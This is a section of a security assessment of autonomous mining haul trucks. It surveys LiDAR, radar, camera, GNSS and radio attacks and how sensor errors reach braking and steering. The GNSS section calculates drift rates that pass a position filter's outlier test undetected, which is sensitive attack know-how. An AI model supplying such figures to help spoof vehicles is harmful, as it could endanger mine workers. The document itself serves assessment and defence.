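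*ATLAS* (2026) simulates false and hidden objects for detectors that combine several LiDAR sweeps, with over 460,000 point clouds from 195 road recordings. It is useful for comparing detectors, but it takes its hiding rates from Sato and colleagues' measurements, so it is not independent evidence that the attack works.

### Mirrors, interference and tampered sensors

An attacker can also deceive LiDAR with a mirror, without sending any light. A pulse that hits the mirror bounces off towards another object and returns by the same path. The sensor then places that object behind the mirror and may miss whatever is really there. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using this effect to add false objects and hide real ones. Random timing and fingerprinting should not help, because the echo comes from the LiDAR's own pulse. *MirrorGuard* (November 2026) presents what it calls the first software-only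 defence that removes these phantom points, so trucks already in service probably do not have one.

*Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) cites a shaped object that, when placed on the roof of a car, hid the whole car from LiDAR in 80% of cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that hiding a car this way becomes harder at close range, because the LiDAR records the object in more detail.

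Some vehicles also use LiDAR to find their own position by matching new data to a map or to earlier sweeps. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack on this method in moving vehicles. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made such attacks work in streets and buildings, where earlier ones often failed because the surroundings offered many features to match. They also showed that comparing LiDAR data with inertial data can reveal the attack. *MirrorDrift* (2026) used a moving mirror instead of a false signal and reports a position error of up to 6.03 m on the AT128. In the earlier lane example, two passing haul trucks had only 2.3 m of clearance each. These attacks matter only for haul trucks that use LiDAR alongside satellite and inertial positioning.

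Radio interference can affect LiDAR too. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes how electromagnetic signals can enter a LiDAR's receiving circuit, its internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer its beam, even in units that have passed strict electromagnetic compatibility tests. Passing these tests therefore does not guarantee that a LiDAR can withstand deliberate interference.

All the false-signal attacks have to keep their signal on the sensor, which is difficult when the vehicle is moving. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) considers malicious software inside the LiDAR, activated by a modulated signal from outside. The attacker then doesn't have to aim at the sensor continuously, but someone first has to get the software into it.

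### Radar

A false radio signal that resembles the radar's own can add an object, move one or change its apparent direction. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker must know the radar's waveform or work it out from earlier transmissions. Changing an object's direction also requires precise control of the angle, and moving an object convincingly requires an unbroken series of false signals. A strong enough signal can saturate the receiver and hide real echoes. Special reflective patches can add or hide objects without a transmitter.

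Distance helps an attacker who transmits false radar signals, because those signals weaken less than true echoes. The echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of distance, since the radio waves spread out on the way there and again on the way back. The false signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square. If the attacker stands next to the object, doubling the truck's distance makes the true echo 16 times weaker but the false signal only four times weaker.

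In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, false radar signals lead to braking or a collision only if the vehicle relies on radar alone. A haul truck may come close to relying on radar alone in thick dust if its software, like Liu and colleagues' system, then stops requiring the LiDAR to agree with the radar. An attacker who waited for such conditions might need to deceive only the radar. Zhang and colleagues sort radar attacks by mechanism and precondition, not by success rate at a given distance, so an assessor needs measurements with the truck's own radar.

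### Cameras and commercial vehicles

An attacker can mislead a camera with a printed pattern, a projected image or strong light. A pattern that works from one position may fail a moment later, because its apparent size, angle and lighting change as the vehicle approaches. An attacker can compensate by optimising the pattern for many views at once. According to Zhang and colleagues, attacks with lasers, strong light or infrared are less effective against close objects, which fill more of the image.

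Abrar and Hariri (2023), in *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used a laser to blind a model car's depth camera and impair its braking. The car weighed 2.7 kg, so the test provides some evidence about the camera but very little about how a haul truck would behave.

Deceiving the detector does not necessarily change how the vehicle drives, even on a full-size car. In *SoK*, another review, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole vehicle. A car that misses a sign at long range can still stop if it detects the sign soon enough, and tracking software can compensate for a few missed frames.

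Commercial systems seem to be harder to attack than research models. A daily.dev summary of research presented in 2025 reports that some published attacks succeeded 100% of the time against one function of a commercial traffic-sign system, but that the results did not generalise. One reason was that commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign presumably has to succeed from the moment it comes into view. The same kind of memory would help a haul truck keep track of a person who disappears from its data, but it could also make a phantom obstacle last longer.

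Commercial vehicles can also be vulnerable. Abrar and Hariri cite experiments in which researchers blinded the cameras of a Tesla Model S and jammed and spoofed its radar. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have undisclosed defences against their LiDAR attacks. A haul truck supplier may have such defences too, but an assessor cannot assume so without evidence.

Even for a haul truck that uses neither traffic signs nor cameras, the lesson about testing the whole vehicle carries over.

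### Slowing the computer

An attack that slows the processing of sensor data leaves the truck with outdated information about the road. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on Pix2Seq, a camera model that describes the objects in an image one after another and stops when it produces an end symbol. Small changes to the image, computed to make the end symbol less likely, kept the model running and raised processing time from about 0.1 s to 3.2 s.

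In a driving simulator, the attacked car then collided with the vehicle it was following in all 40 runs. It had no collisions without the attack. The car's software could compensate for some delay by predicting where the other vehicle would be, but such predictions usually extend only about 2 s ahead.

The attack also made the model report wrong objects, so the collision rate does not isolate the effect of delay. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model completely and could place a sticker by the road or on the camera. The delay depends on using a model whose workload can grow almost without limit. A detector that does the same number of calculations for every image would not slow down in this way.

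The idea also applies to LiDAR. Chen and colleagues cite SlowLiDAR, an attack that increased LiDAR detection's processing time by more than 3,000%. A 3,000% increase would lengthen the 90 ms that Liu and colleagues' mining system needed to 2.8 s, during which a truck at 40 km/h would travel 31 m. This is only an illustration, since SlowLiDAR targeted different software. Zhang and colleagues also consider it unclear whether a real laser could reliably produce the point patterns calculated for such attacks.

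Delaying one sensor's data can be enough to disrupt sensor fusion. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second in recorded road scenes, a detector that combines LiDAR and camera data missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. They added the delay directly to the data, without attacking a sensor.

### Deceiving two sensors at once

To deceive two sensors, an attacker usually has to create errors that agree in position and time and last as long as the vehicle keeps checking. Light that scatters LiDAR points may leave a radar echo unchanged. Most attack research avoids this difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning with sensor fusion in place.

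Two kinds of attack have worked on systems that combine LiDAR and cameras. In one, researchers designed a physical object that both sensors failed to detect. According to Chen and colleagues, they assumed full access to the vehicle's software. In the other, the attacker manipulated only the LiDAR, placing false points so that the LiDAR data dominated the combined result. Attacks with mirrors exploit a similar weakness. An object that only the LiDAR detects is not always a sign of attack, and software that always trusted the camera would miss real obstacles in the dark.

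The difficulty of an attack depends on the fusion rule. If the truck brakes when either LiDAR or radar detects something, the attacker has to deceive both to hide an obstacle but only one to create a phantom. If the truck brakes only when both agree, the attacker can hide an obstacle by deceiving one sensor. Requiring agreement reduces false stops in dust, so a supplier has a commercial reason to prefer it. An assessor should ask which rule applies in each kind of weather, at each speed and in reverse.

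These road demonstrations combined LiDAR with cameras, whereas the haul trucks described earlier combine it with radar, so the results do not show how radar would respond to the same objects. A plastic shape that confuses LiDAR and a camera might still return a clear radar echo, or hardly any, depending on its material and what lies behind it.

### From road vehicles to haul trucks

The measured effects of interference on a sensor apply most directly to a haul truck that uses the same sensor model with the same settings. The difference in speed matters little, since the road tests reached 60 km/h, close to the top speed of a large haul truck. An assessor has to infer the effects of the remaining differences, some of which help the attacker.

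A mine's clearest advantage is controlled access. In the road test, the laser stood beside a private road where nobody would interfere with it. A stranger could not easily set one up next to a haul road. From 110 m, the longest distance in that test, a device outside the fence could reach only roads near the fence, but 110 m was the test's starting distance rather than a physical limit. Controlled access also does not keep out employees, contractors and technicians, who are already inside. Someone could place a mirror or patterned object in a single visit, and a spare part could bring in a sensor containing malicious software.

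Sensor height and terrain make aiming harder. Sato and colleagues assumed a straight, flat road and a known, fixed sensor height. A truck 50 m up a 10% ramp is about 5 m higher than at the foot, so an attacker on level ground would have to follow it vertically as well as sideways. Sensor height also changes with load, because a loaded truck sits lower on its suspension. A high sensor also views shaped objects from a different angle, so a roof object designed to deceive a LiDAR at car height may look quite different.

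Vibration should make false signals less reliable, but the road tests do not show by how much. One degree of roll moves a sensor mounted 5 m above the ground about 9 cm sideways, and an aiming error of 0.1 degrees at 100 m misses by about 17 cm. A rough haul road could interrupt an attack that was continuous on a smooth test road. If the attack hides an obstacle, brief interruptions might not protect a truck whose software ignores isolated detections. Vibration from the road also does not protect trucks standing still near the excavator or in a queue.

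Dust weakens the attacker's light, and Zhang and colleagues note that bad weather degrades attacks as well as LiDAR. Dust may still help the attacker on balance, because a true echo crosses it twice while the attacker's light crosses it once. If half the light gets through in each direction, the attacker's signal falls to a half and the echo to a quarter. Dust filters that delete weak returns would tend to keep the stronger false ones. Dust would soon cover a mirror or a pattern meant to fool a camera, so somebody would have to clean it.

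Haul trucks pass the same point repeatedly, in both directions and on nearly the same line, so an attacker could observe where an attack failed and adjust it before the next truck arrived. On a public road, a particular driverless car may pass a given spot only once, at an unpredictable speed and in an unpredictable lane. If someone compares the trips, the mine can also use this repetition to notice objects that appear or vanish at one place.

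If all the trucks in a fleet have the same sensors and software, an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. Sensor fusion does not protect the fleet if every truck has the same weak combination. Mixing sensor models could limit the damage. In Sato and colleagues' comparison of LiDARs, the flooding attack removed over 200,000 points from one model and only 113 from another. However, each model in a mixed fleet needs its own tests, thresholds and spare parts.

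Suppliers do not publish their haul truck software, which makes it harder to design patterns for a particular detection model. Cao and colleagues argued that an attacker could obtain a car's software by reverse engineering. This would be harder for an outsider to do with a haul truck, though not necessarily for somebody who maintains one. Secrecy does not protect against flooding, because that attack destroys the data before any detection model receives it. Because the software is secret, the assessor also cannot predict from road results how the truck will respond to false objects, since changing only the training data moved one detector's average from 10 to 100%.

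## Assessing false positions and lost messages

A haul truck with working obstacle sensors can still drive in the wrong lane if its position estimate is wrong. An assessor has to find out how large an error in satellite positions and radio messages the software would accept as normal.

### How the position filter works

Software commonly combines GNSS with motion sensors in a Kalman filter. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, counted 18 papers on combining position sensors at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, and 14 of them used one. The filter first predicts the vehicle's position by adding the movement measured by the inertial unit to the last estimate. When a GNSS position arrives, the filter moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

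new estimate = prediction + K × (GNSS position − prediction)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1. For a position along one axis it is

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction (its typical error squared) and R is the variance of the GNSS position. If the prediction is typically 5 cm out and GNSS 15 cm, K is 0.1, so the filter corrects a tenth of the difference at each update. Wheel odometry can enter as a further measurement, which corrects the estimated speed instead of the position.

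The filter checks how far each GNSS position lies from the predicted position before using it. A common test squares the difference, divides the result by P + R and rejects the position if the answer exceeds 3.84. Correct positions fail this test about 5% of the time. The limit in the example is about 31 cm, so the filter would reject a false jump of several metres and the estimate would not move.

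However, the limit changes with conditions. If, for example, GNSS drops out for ten seconds and the typical prediction error grows to 2.5 m, the limit rises to 4.9 m and K rises above 0.99. The filter then moves its estimate almost all the way to the next position it accepts. An assessor should therefore test wrong positions straight after an outage as well as during normal driving.

### Driving without GNSS

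Jamming usually causes a noticeable loss of GNSS, after which the truck estimates its position from its motion sensors until it stops or the signal returns. Benz, Gehrt and colleagues (2023), in *Speed Sensor-Aided Navigation Filter for Robust Localization in GNSS-Denied Mining Environments*, measured how quickly this estimate becomes inaccurate. They drove a small articulated dumper by remote control at about 5 km/h and later removed the GNSS data for part of each drive.

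With only the inertial unit, the position estimate was wrong by up to 201 m during an 80-second outage, although the dumper travelled only about 110 m in that time. Benz and colleagues then added an optical sensor that measures forward and sideways speed over the ground. The mean position error was 0.24 m on a 190-second drive through a gravel pit, during which there was a 90-second outage.

That result does not apply directly to a haul truck at normal speed. The mean heading error in the gravel pit was 0.77 degrees, and a constant error of that size would put a truck travelling at 40 km/h about 13 m to one side after 90 seconds. The optical sensor also had to sit 25 to 45 cm above the ground, and it gave no valid data below about 2 km/h, a speed a truck may drop below as it approaches an excavator. In the 80-second test, the return of GNSS briefly disturbed the estimate. A supplier should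 be able to show how its truck's position error grows with time and distance, and how far the estimate jumps when an outage ends.

### Slow drift that passes the test

Spoofing, unlike jamming, may go unnoticed. The survey *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) describes false signals that match the real ones at first and then shift the position by increasing amounts. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) explains that many small steps in the same direction are much harder to detect than one jump.

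A simplified example shows why. Suppose the motion sensors are exact, GNSS has no random noise, and the error in the GNSS position grows by r at each update. The filter removes a fraction K of the mismatch each time, and the drift adds r before the next update:

next mismatch = (1 − K) × mismatch + r

The mismatch stops growing at r/K, where the filter removes as much as the drift adds. If the filter rejects only mismatches larger than G, it never rejects a drift with r below KG. For illustration, with K = 0.1, G = 0.3 m and ten updates a second, this limit is 3 cm per update, or 0.3 m/s. The last column of the table uses the 2.3 m of clearance that each of the two passing trucks had in the lane example.

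| Drift of GNSS position | Mismatch settles at | Result of the test | Time until the estimate is 2.3 m wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 0.05 m | Accepted | 47 s |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m | Accepted | 24 s |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m | Just accepted | 9 s |
| 0.5 m/s | Would reach 0.5 m | Rejected after 0.9 s | Never (error stays at 0.14 m) |

As with a constant position error, the truck moves the opposite way while the control room sees it in its lane.

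Noise makes the fastest of these drifts harder to hide, because when the mismatch is close to the limit, noise would push about half of the GNSS positions over it. But many filters also use GNSS to correct their speed estimate, so they gradually treat a steady drift as real sideways movement, and the mismatch shrinks. The test may then pass a drift faster than 0.3 m/s, provided it starts gently. An accurate speed measurement independent of GNSS limits this effect, so an assessor should ask whether the truck has one and how much weight the filter gives it.

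A cumulative test can detect drift that passes the test on single positions. It averages recent mismatches with their signs, so random errors mostly cancel while a drift remains. With the typical errors given earlier, a single mismatch varies by about 16 cm, but the average of 50 varies by only about 2 cm if the errors are independent. Over the first five seconds, a drift of 0.1 m/s produces an average mismatch of about 8 cm, well outside the normal variation. By then, the position estimate is only about 40 cm wrong. But real GNSS errors can persist for many seconds, so a working system needs a higher threshold to avoid frequent false alarms.

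An independent position source can also catch the drift, even if it is less precise than GNSS. If the truck also located itself by matching LiDAR data to mapped earth banks, and raised an alarm when the two positions differed by more than 1 m, it would detect the 0.3 m/s drift after about four seconds. This works only if the LiDAR position is independent of GNSS. If the software uses the GNSS estimate to decide where on the map to look for a match, both positions may drift together.

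### Attacks on combined positioning

Shen and colleagues wrote that, before 2020, engineers generally expected sensor fusion to defeat GPS spoofing. They tested this on Apollo's position filter, which combined GNSS and inertial data with positions found by matching LiDAR scans to a map, and had a reported accuracy of 5.4 cm. For each ten-second stretch of a four-minute recorded drive, they searched for the false GNSS positions that would do the most damage.

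In 76% of the stretches, even these false positions could not move the estimate by as much as 0.9 m, the distance needed to put a car off a local road. The LiDAR corrected the estimate five times between GNSS updates and removed most of the error. In 14% of the stretches, the estimate moved by more than 2 m. The false positions had pulled it so far off that the filter began to reject the correct LiDAR positions as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It occurred mostly when the filter and the LiDAR matching both had unusually high uncertainty.

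They then designed an attack, FusionRipper, that increases the false offset once the filter seems to be in such a period. The attacker must be able to follow the car and track its position closely. The table gives the share of starting points from which attacks lasting up to two minutes succeeded.

| Attack on Apollo's filter | Car leaves the road | Car enters the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random false positions, one recorded drive | 3.7% | 0.2% |
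| FusionRipper, settings chosen using other drives | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| FusionRipper, best settings for each of six drives | at least 97% | at least 91.3% |

The middle row is the best guide to a real attack, because an attacker cannot try every setting on a future drive. Its figures come from five of the drives, with 90 seconds allowed for each trial used to choose the settings. Entering the oncoming lane of a local road required an error of 2.4 m, about the same as the clearance in the haul truck example.

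All of this evidence comes from recordings and simulation. In a simulator, a car running the complete Apollo software hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. Shen and colleagues did not test a real vehicle because of the cost and the laws on GPS spoofing. They also tried two general-purpose filters that were accurate only to 1 to 2 m. With these filters, even random false positions took the car off the road from more than 95% of starting points, so a poorly tuned filter may offer little protection.

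The published descriptions of Hitachi's and Komatsu's trucks mention no LiDAR positioning. If a truck has no second source of position data, an attacker does not need the take-over effect. When Shen and colleagues removed the LiDAR positions from a simulated drive, the error grew exponentially.

Chang (2025), in *Spoofing Attack Technology of Autonomous Vehicle Multi-Sensor Navigation System*, later examined when such attacks succeed and found that GNSS uncertainty and sensor update rates also matter. Chang used maps of the visible sky and models of rain, snow and fog to predict where and in what weather spoofing would be easy. The success rate exceeded 70% in the places rated easy and 57% in the weather rated easy. Bad weather makes LiDAR positions less certain, so the filter gives GNSS more weight. Dust in a pit could have the same effect on a truck that uses LiDAR for positioning, but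 Chang's models did not include it.

Detectors have improved too. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare the distance and direction between successive GNSS positions with the movement that onboard sensors measure. Neural networks then track the difference, its rate of change, and how that rate changes. On two of three datasets from a real road vehicle, the detector had the highest F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of the models compared, at 0.95 and 0.98. In one dataset, it detected both attacks within four samples of their start.

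Two attacks are too few to establish a detection rate, and an F1 score does not measure how often a mine's trucks would stop unnecessarily. At ten checks a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 36 false alarms an hour for each truck. Sabir and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot alter the motion measurements, but wheel slip could also alter them.

Detection also has to be fast. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites a monitor that adds up small discrepancies and detects slow, centimetre-level deviations in under 60 seconds. In a minute, a drift of 4 cm/s would use up the 2.3 m of clearance. The paper adds camera images as a further check, because a false route can pass purely numerical checks if it fits both the vehicle's real motion and the road network. Camera images may be less useful at a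 mine, where an unpaved road can look much the same for hundreds of metres and the landmarks move.

### Pit walls, reflections and solar storms

Natural errors can also pass the filter's test. Dasgupta, Irfan and colleagues explain in *Detection and mitigation of spoofing attacks in-based autonomous ground vehicle navigation systems* that a receiver needs at least four satellites because it has to calculate three coordinates and its own clock error. A pit wall hides the satellites behind it, and those that remain lie in a smaller part of the sky, which makes the position less precise.

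Using several satellite systems helps when pit walls block signals. iTnews' *WA researchers improve SatNav accuracy* describes an early test of this at an open-pit mine, combining GPS, Galileo and BeiDou. Benz and colleagues cite work on ground-based transmitters that fill gaps in satellite coverage, but these need a clear line of sight to the trucks, and the mine has to site them carefully as the pit changes.

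Walls and large machines also reflect satellite signals. The reflected signal travels further, so the receiver calculates the wrong distance to the satellite. Corrections from the base station cannot remove this error because the base station receives different reflections. If a truck waits beside a wall, the error may change slowly as the satellites move, making it look much like a spoofed drift.

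When corrections from the base station stop arriving, position accuracy falls from centimetres towards metres. The receiver usually reports the change, so an assessor needs to check that the truck acts on the report. Wrong corrections are harder to notice. If somebody enters the base station's coordinates 2 m too far east, every truck that uses that station will have the same error. Comparing the trucks' positions with one another would not reveal it, but parking a truck over a surveyed point and comparing its position with the surveyed coordinates would.

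Solar activity can disturb GNSS over a whole region. Canadian Mining Journal's *Precision beyond the noise* cites a Brazilian study from 2014 in which disturbances in the upper atmosphere caused errors of up to 2.29 m to the east and 1.84 m to the north, even with base station corrections. The eastward error alone would use up almost all of the 2.3 m clearance. Mines in Alberta have noticed similar deviations during the last three peaks of solar activity, and the loss of accuracy may not be obvious at first. Trimble employees wrote the article, and the company sells a product to reduce these errors, but the Brazilian measurements do not depend on Trimble's claims about the product.

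iTnews' *Miners battle GPS issues after solar flare* reports that a solar flare disrupted fleet systems at Australian mines, and names BHP, Rio Tinto and AngloGold Ashanti. It does not establish that any driverless truck left its lane. Advanced Navigation's *Are Autonomous Haulage Stoppages Frustrating You?* describes a 400-tonne truck stopping at the bottom of a pit when its GNSS signal degraded, but this is a supplier's illustration rather than a documented incident.

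None of these accounts involves deliberate interference. In an opinion piece, Cawse (2026) reports that GPS interference affected more than 122,000 commercial flights in the first months of 2026, but names no affected mine. Unintentional interference is a more ordinary possibility. *Recognising, mitigating and adapting to GNSS interference (jamming or spoofing)*, guidance from the Australian aviation regulator CASA, lists radars, microwave links and an aircraft's own systems as unintentional sources, and describes their effects as generally localised and intermittent. By analogy, a newly installed radio on a haul truck could disturb the receiver beside it, so the mine should repeat its GNSS checks after installing one.

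Position accuracy is difficult to measure on a moving vehicle. Bickson, Zhou and colleagues report in *Testing of Ground Truth Instruments* that NIOSH researchers drove two small vehicles over surveyed strips. The average error was under 1 cm along each axis when the receivers stood still, but 1.34 m when they moved with base station corrections. The error was 1.38 m even at about 2 km/h, and the corrections made almost no difference on the larger vehicle, so most of the error in motion probably came from the test method and not from GNSS. Any mine that uses GNSS to check another sensor should first measure the error of the whole test set-up in motion, since an error of 1.3 m could hide much of the 2 m distance bias in the error budget.

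### Late, missing and forged messages

The radio network carries GNSS corrections, permission lines, stop commands and the positions of crewed vehicles. *Autonomous Haulage Systems in the Mining Industry* (Gaber, El Jazouli and colleagues, 2021) reported that mines with an AHS relied entirely on wireless communication, using standard Wi-Fi on unlicensed frequencies. Other users can interfere with these networks, and attackers can jam them or disconnect a device with forged messages. The paper is a literature review with no tests on haul trucks, and much of its attack evidence comes from cars and general industrial networks.

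Not every AHS stops the whole fleet when it loses communication with a single machine, although Gaber and colleagues write that this happens. A Hitachi truck can finish the section of road it holds, and in the December 2019 outage in Western Australia, the AHS held back trucks near the vehicles that had lost their connections. An assessor should ask which trucks stop, how soon, and whether a person on site can tell why.

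If messages from a crewed vehicle stop arriving, the AHS has only the vehicle's last reported position. After t seconds, a vehicle travelling at speed v could be anywhere within a distance vt of that position along the roads. At 40 km/h, that distance is 56 m after five seconds, so a safety zone of fixed size around that position soon becomes too small.

Designers also have reason not to stop the trucks at the first missing message. If a vehicle sends one message a second and 10% are lost at random, three or more in a row will be lost about 26 times in an eight-hour shift. In practice, losses tend to cluster where a pit wall or a large machine blocks the signal. An average loss rate is therefore not very informative, and a supplier should report the longest gaps and where they occurred.

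A delayed message can be worse than a missing one if the software treats it as current. At 40 km/h, each second of delay adds 11 m to the error in a truck's reported position, or to the distance it travels before it begins to respond to a stop command. Time stamps reveal the delay only if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. Many systems set their clocks by GNSS, and Dasgupta and colleagues note that spoofing can falsify the time as well as the position.

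A forged message can give a false location for a real vehicle, or it can report a vehicle that does not exist, which may stop a truck. Gaber and colleagues warn that an unauthorised emergency message sent among the trucks could disrupt the mine. Digital signatures let a truck reject messages from unknown senders. A time stamp or counter inside the signed message lets it reject a genuine message that someone has recorded and resent, but neither measure protects against jamming.

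Gaber and colleagues expect private LTE, a mobile phone network that the mine runs itself, to give better coverage and more control than Wi-Fi, but they point out that LTE and 5G are also vulnerable to jamming. There is little public data on accidental interference at mines. Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, inspected 58 sites for *Licensing integrity* (2021) and found unlicensed radio use at 14 of them, but none of those 14 had caused interference to others. Only three of the 58 were resource industry sites, all of them compliant, and the inspections focused mainly on two-way radios rather than AHS networks.

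A signature also cannot show that the position in a message is correct. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) describes a physical test in which false GNSS signals corrupted the data of the units that exchange messages between vehicles and the roadside. Earlier studies had relied on simulation. This test used road equipment, but a mine's site awareness system has the same weakness, because it broadcasts whatever position the crewed vehicle's receiver calculates.

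The error may also be harder to notice in a crewed vehicle than in a driverless truck. A driverless truck with a false position drifts off its route, and somebody may see it. The driver of a light vehicle steers by looking at the road, so the vehicle behaves normally even if its reported position is 20 m out. The driver might notice the error only by carefully comparing the display with the surroundings. An assessor can test the effect of a false position on a closed road by adding a known offset to the position that a parked, empty vehicle reports, and measuring how far from the real vehicle an approaching truck begins to slow.

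## Tracing a wrong reading through to a wrong manoeuvre

An error in the truck's estimate of its own position directly affects the steering, because the controller steers to correct what looks like a deviation from the planned path. In most driverless vehicles, an error in the obstacle sensors first passes through several processing stages, any of which can remove it or make it larger. Detection finds objects in each LiDAR sweep or camera image. Tracking links the detections over time and estimates how fast each object is moving. Planning predicts where the objects will be and chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking commands.

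### How a tracker confirms and drops objects

Trackers usually use two thresholds to decide when to report an object and when to drop it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes this design. The tracker reports an object only after H detections in a row, which filters out brief phantom obstacles. It drops the object only after R frames in a row without a matching detection, which keeps the track through brief gaps in detection. The paper cites recommended settings of 0.2 s for H and 2 s for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

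While the tracker follows an object, a Kalman filter estimates the object's position and speed, much as the truck's position filter does for the truck. If R frames pass without a match, the tracker deletes the track and its speed estimate. When the object reappears, the tracker treats it as new and does not report it until the sensors have detected it H more times.

After starting a new track, the software also needs time to re-estimate the object's speed. Suppose a LiDAR measures the object's distance every 0.1 s with a typical error of 20 cm. A speed calculated from two consecutive measurements has a typical error of 2.8 m/s, or about 10 km/h. Fitting a line through a full second of measurements reduces this to about 0.2 m/s. Radar measures closing speed directly, so it can shorten the delay if the software uses that measurement.

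Until then, the software's estimate of a moving vehicle's speed may be badly wrong. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a truck and a water cart are 100 m apart and driving towards each other, each at 40 km/h, the time to collision is 4.5 s. Software that gives each new track a starting speed of zero would at first treat the cart as stationary and calculate 9 s.

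Because of the two thresholds, the timing of errors can matter more than their number. In the open-pit test by Liu and colleagues, the system missed up to 15 of 75 frames of a distant gravel pile. A tracker that drops an object after five missed frames in a row would lose the pile in about 1% of approaches if the 15 misses fell at random, but in every approach if they came in one block. Mud, dust clouds and misaligned sensors tend to cause errors in blocks.

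For the same reason, attacks that only hide an object from the detector often fail. Jia and colleagues calculate that such an attack needs a success rate above 98% per frame to defeat a tracker with a 60-frame memory. Even at 98%, the chance of hiding the object for 60 frames in a row is about 30%.

Tracking can also prolong an error. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a phantom object that appears in only some frames can become continuous after tracking, because the tracker fills the gaps as it does for a real object. Placing a phantom less than 5 m in front of a modern LiDAR is difficult, but a moving phantom further away can lead the planner to predict a collision and brake hard. Zhang and colleagues derived this sequence of events from published attacks and did not measure how often it works.

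### Injecting errors after detection

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested what happens to braking when the detector is wrong. They simulated a car with LiDAR, a tracker, adaptive cruise control, and automatic emergency braking that acted when the time to collision fell below 1.2 s. They ran six kinds of road scenario 120 times each without added errors, then repeated them with errors added to the list of detected objects.

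The errors imitated the effects that specially shaped objects have had on LiDAR in other studies, but Ganiuly and colleagues did not carry out a physical attack or alter the LiDAR data. Their results therefore show what follows a detection error, not how easily an attacker could cause one.

| Injected error | Effect on braking | Effect on safety or driving |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle missing for more than 0.4 s, highway | Began 0.6 s late on average | Collision in 27.3% of runs, none without the error |
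| Vehicle missing, stop-and-go traffic | Not reported | Gap below 1 m in 34.6% of runs, 2.3% without the error |
| Phantom obstacle, highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs | Headway below 1.2 s afterwards in 38.7% of affected runs |
| Distance 20% too long, highway | Began 0.5 s late on average | Time to collision below 1 s in 18.7% of runs |
| Distance too short, stop-and-go traffic | 46.2% more emergency braking | Average speed 8.1% lower |
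| Object flickering between frames | Alternating braking and acceleration in 52.4% of runs | Average jerk (rate of change of acceleration) 2.7 times as high |

The highway collisions happened after the lead vehicle reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate, although the vehicle was already too close. In 72.6% of the runs with false emergency braking, the phantom obstacle lasted less than 0.3 s.

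The reported 0.5 s delay from the distance error may include late braking by the cruise control. If the distance reads 20% too long and the closing speed is correct, the emergency brake acts at a true time to collision of 1.0 s instead of 1.2 s, a delay of only 0.2 s. If the tracker instead calculates the closing speed from the same distances, the speed is also 20% too high and the errors cancel out, but a fixed error of 2 m would not. An assessor should therefore inject both fixed and proportional errors, and check how the truck obtains its closing speed.

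Some of the paper's figures conflict. It reports that peak deceleration during emergency braking never exceeded 6.0 m/s² without added errors, but later reports that it exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of cases. The shortest time to collision it gives without added errors is 1.6 s, so a brake set to trigger at 1.2 s should not have activated, yet it did in 6.1% of those runs. The paper does not give the vehicles' speeds. The mechanisms are plausible, but the exact percentages are a poor basis for a safety case.

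### What simple safeguards changed

Ganiuly and colleagues then added three safeguards to the controller without changing the detector. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. Limiting how quickly the braking command could change eliminated the alternating braking in 78.5% of affected runs. Slowing down when detections became unstable cut highway collisions with a lead vehicle missing from the detections from 27.3% to 9.4%, while average travel time rose by 6.8%.

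With all three safeguards, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9% and false emergency braking by 54.1%. The three-frame rule alone reduced false emergency braking by more. The paper does not explain the difference, which might come from interactions between the safeguards or from averaging over different runs.

Each safeguard could also cause problems on a haul truck. At 40 km/h, with ten LiDAR sweeps a second, a truck travels 2.2 m while waiting for two more detections. Limiting changes in the braking command slows a genuine emergency stop as well as a false one, although it might help the tyres keep their grip on a wet road. Ganiuly and colleagues do not report how much the three-frame rule alone delayed braking for real obstacles, and an assessor would need that number before accepting the rule.

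### Lasting and intermittent errors

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method in a different situation. A simulated car had to cross a one-way street through gaps between five vehicles that had the right of way. The researchers injected errors between perception and control in 9,661 runs and compared these with 8,695 runs without injected errors.

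| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 |
| Blind region to one side | 4.9 |
| Sensor pointing in the wrong direction | 2.5 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 |
| Delayed data | 1.8 |
| Proportional distance error | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

These ratios are relative to a low baseline collision rate. The published regression implies collisions in about 1.3% of runs without injected errors and 3.9% of runs with them.

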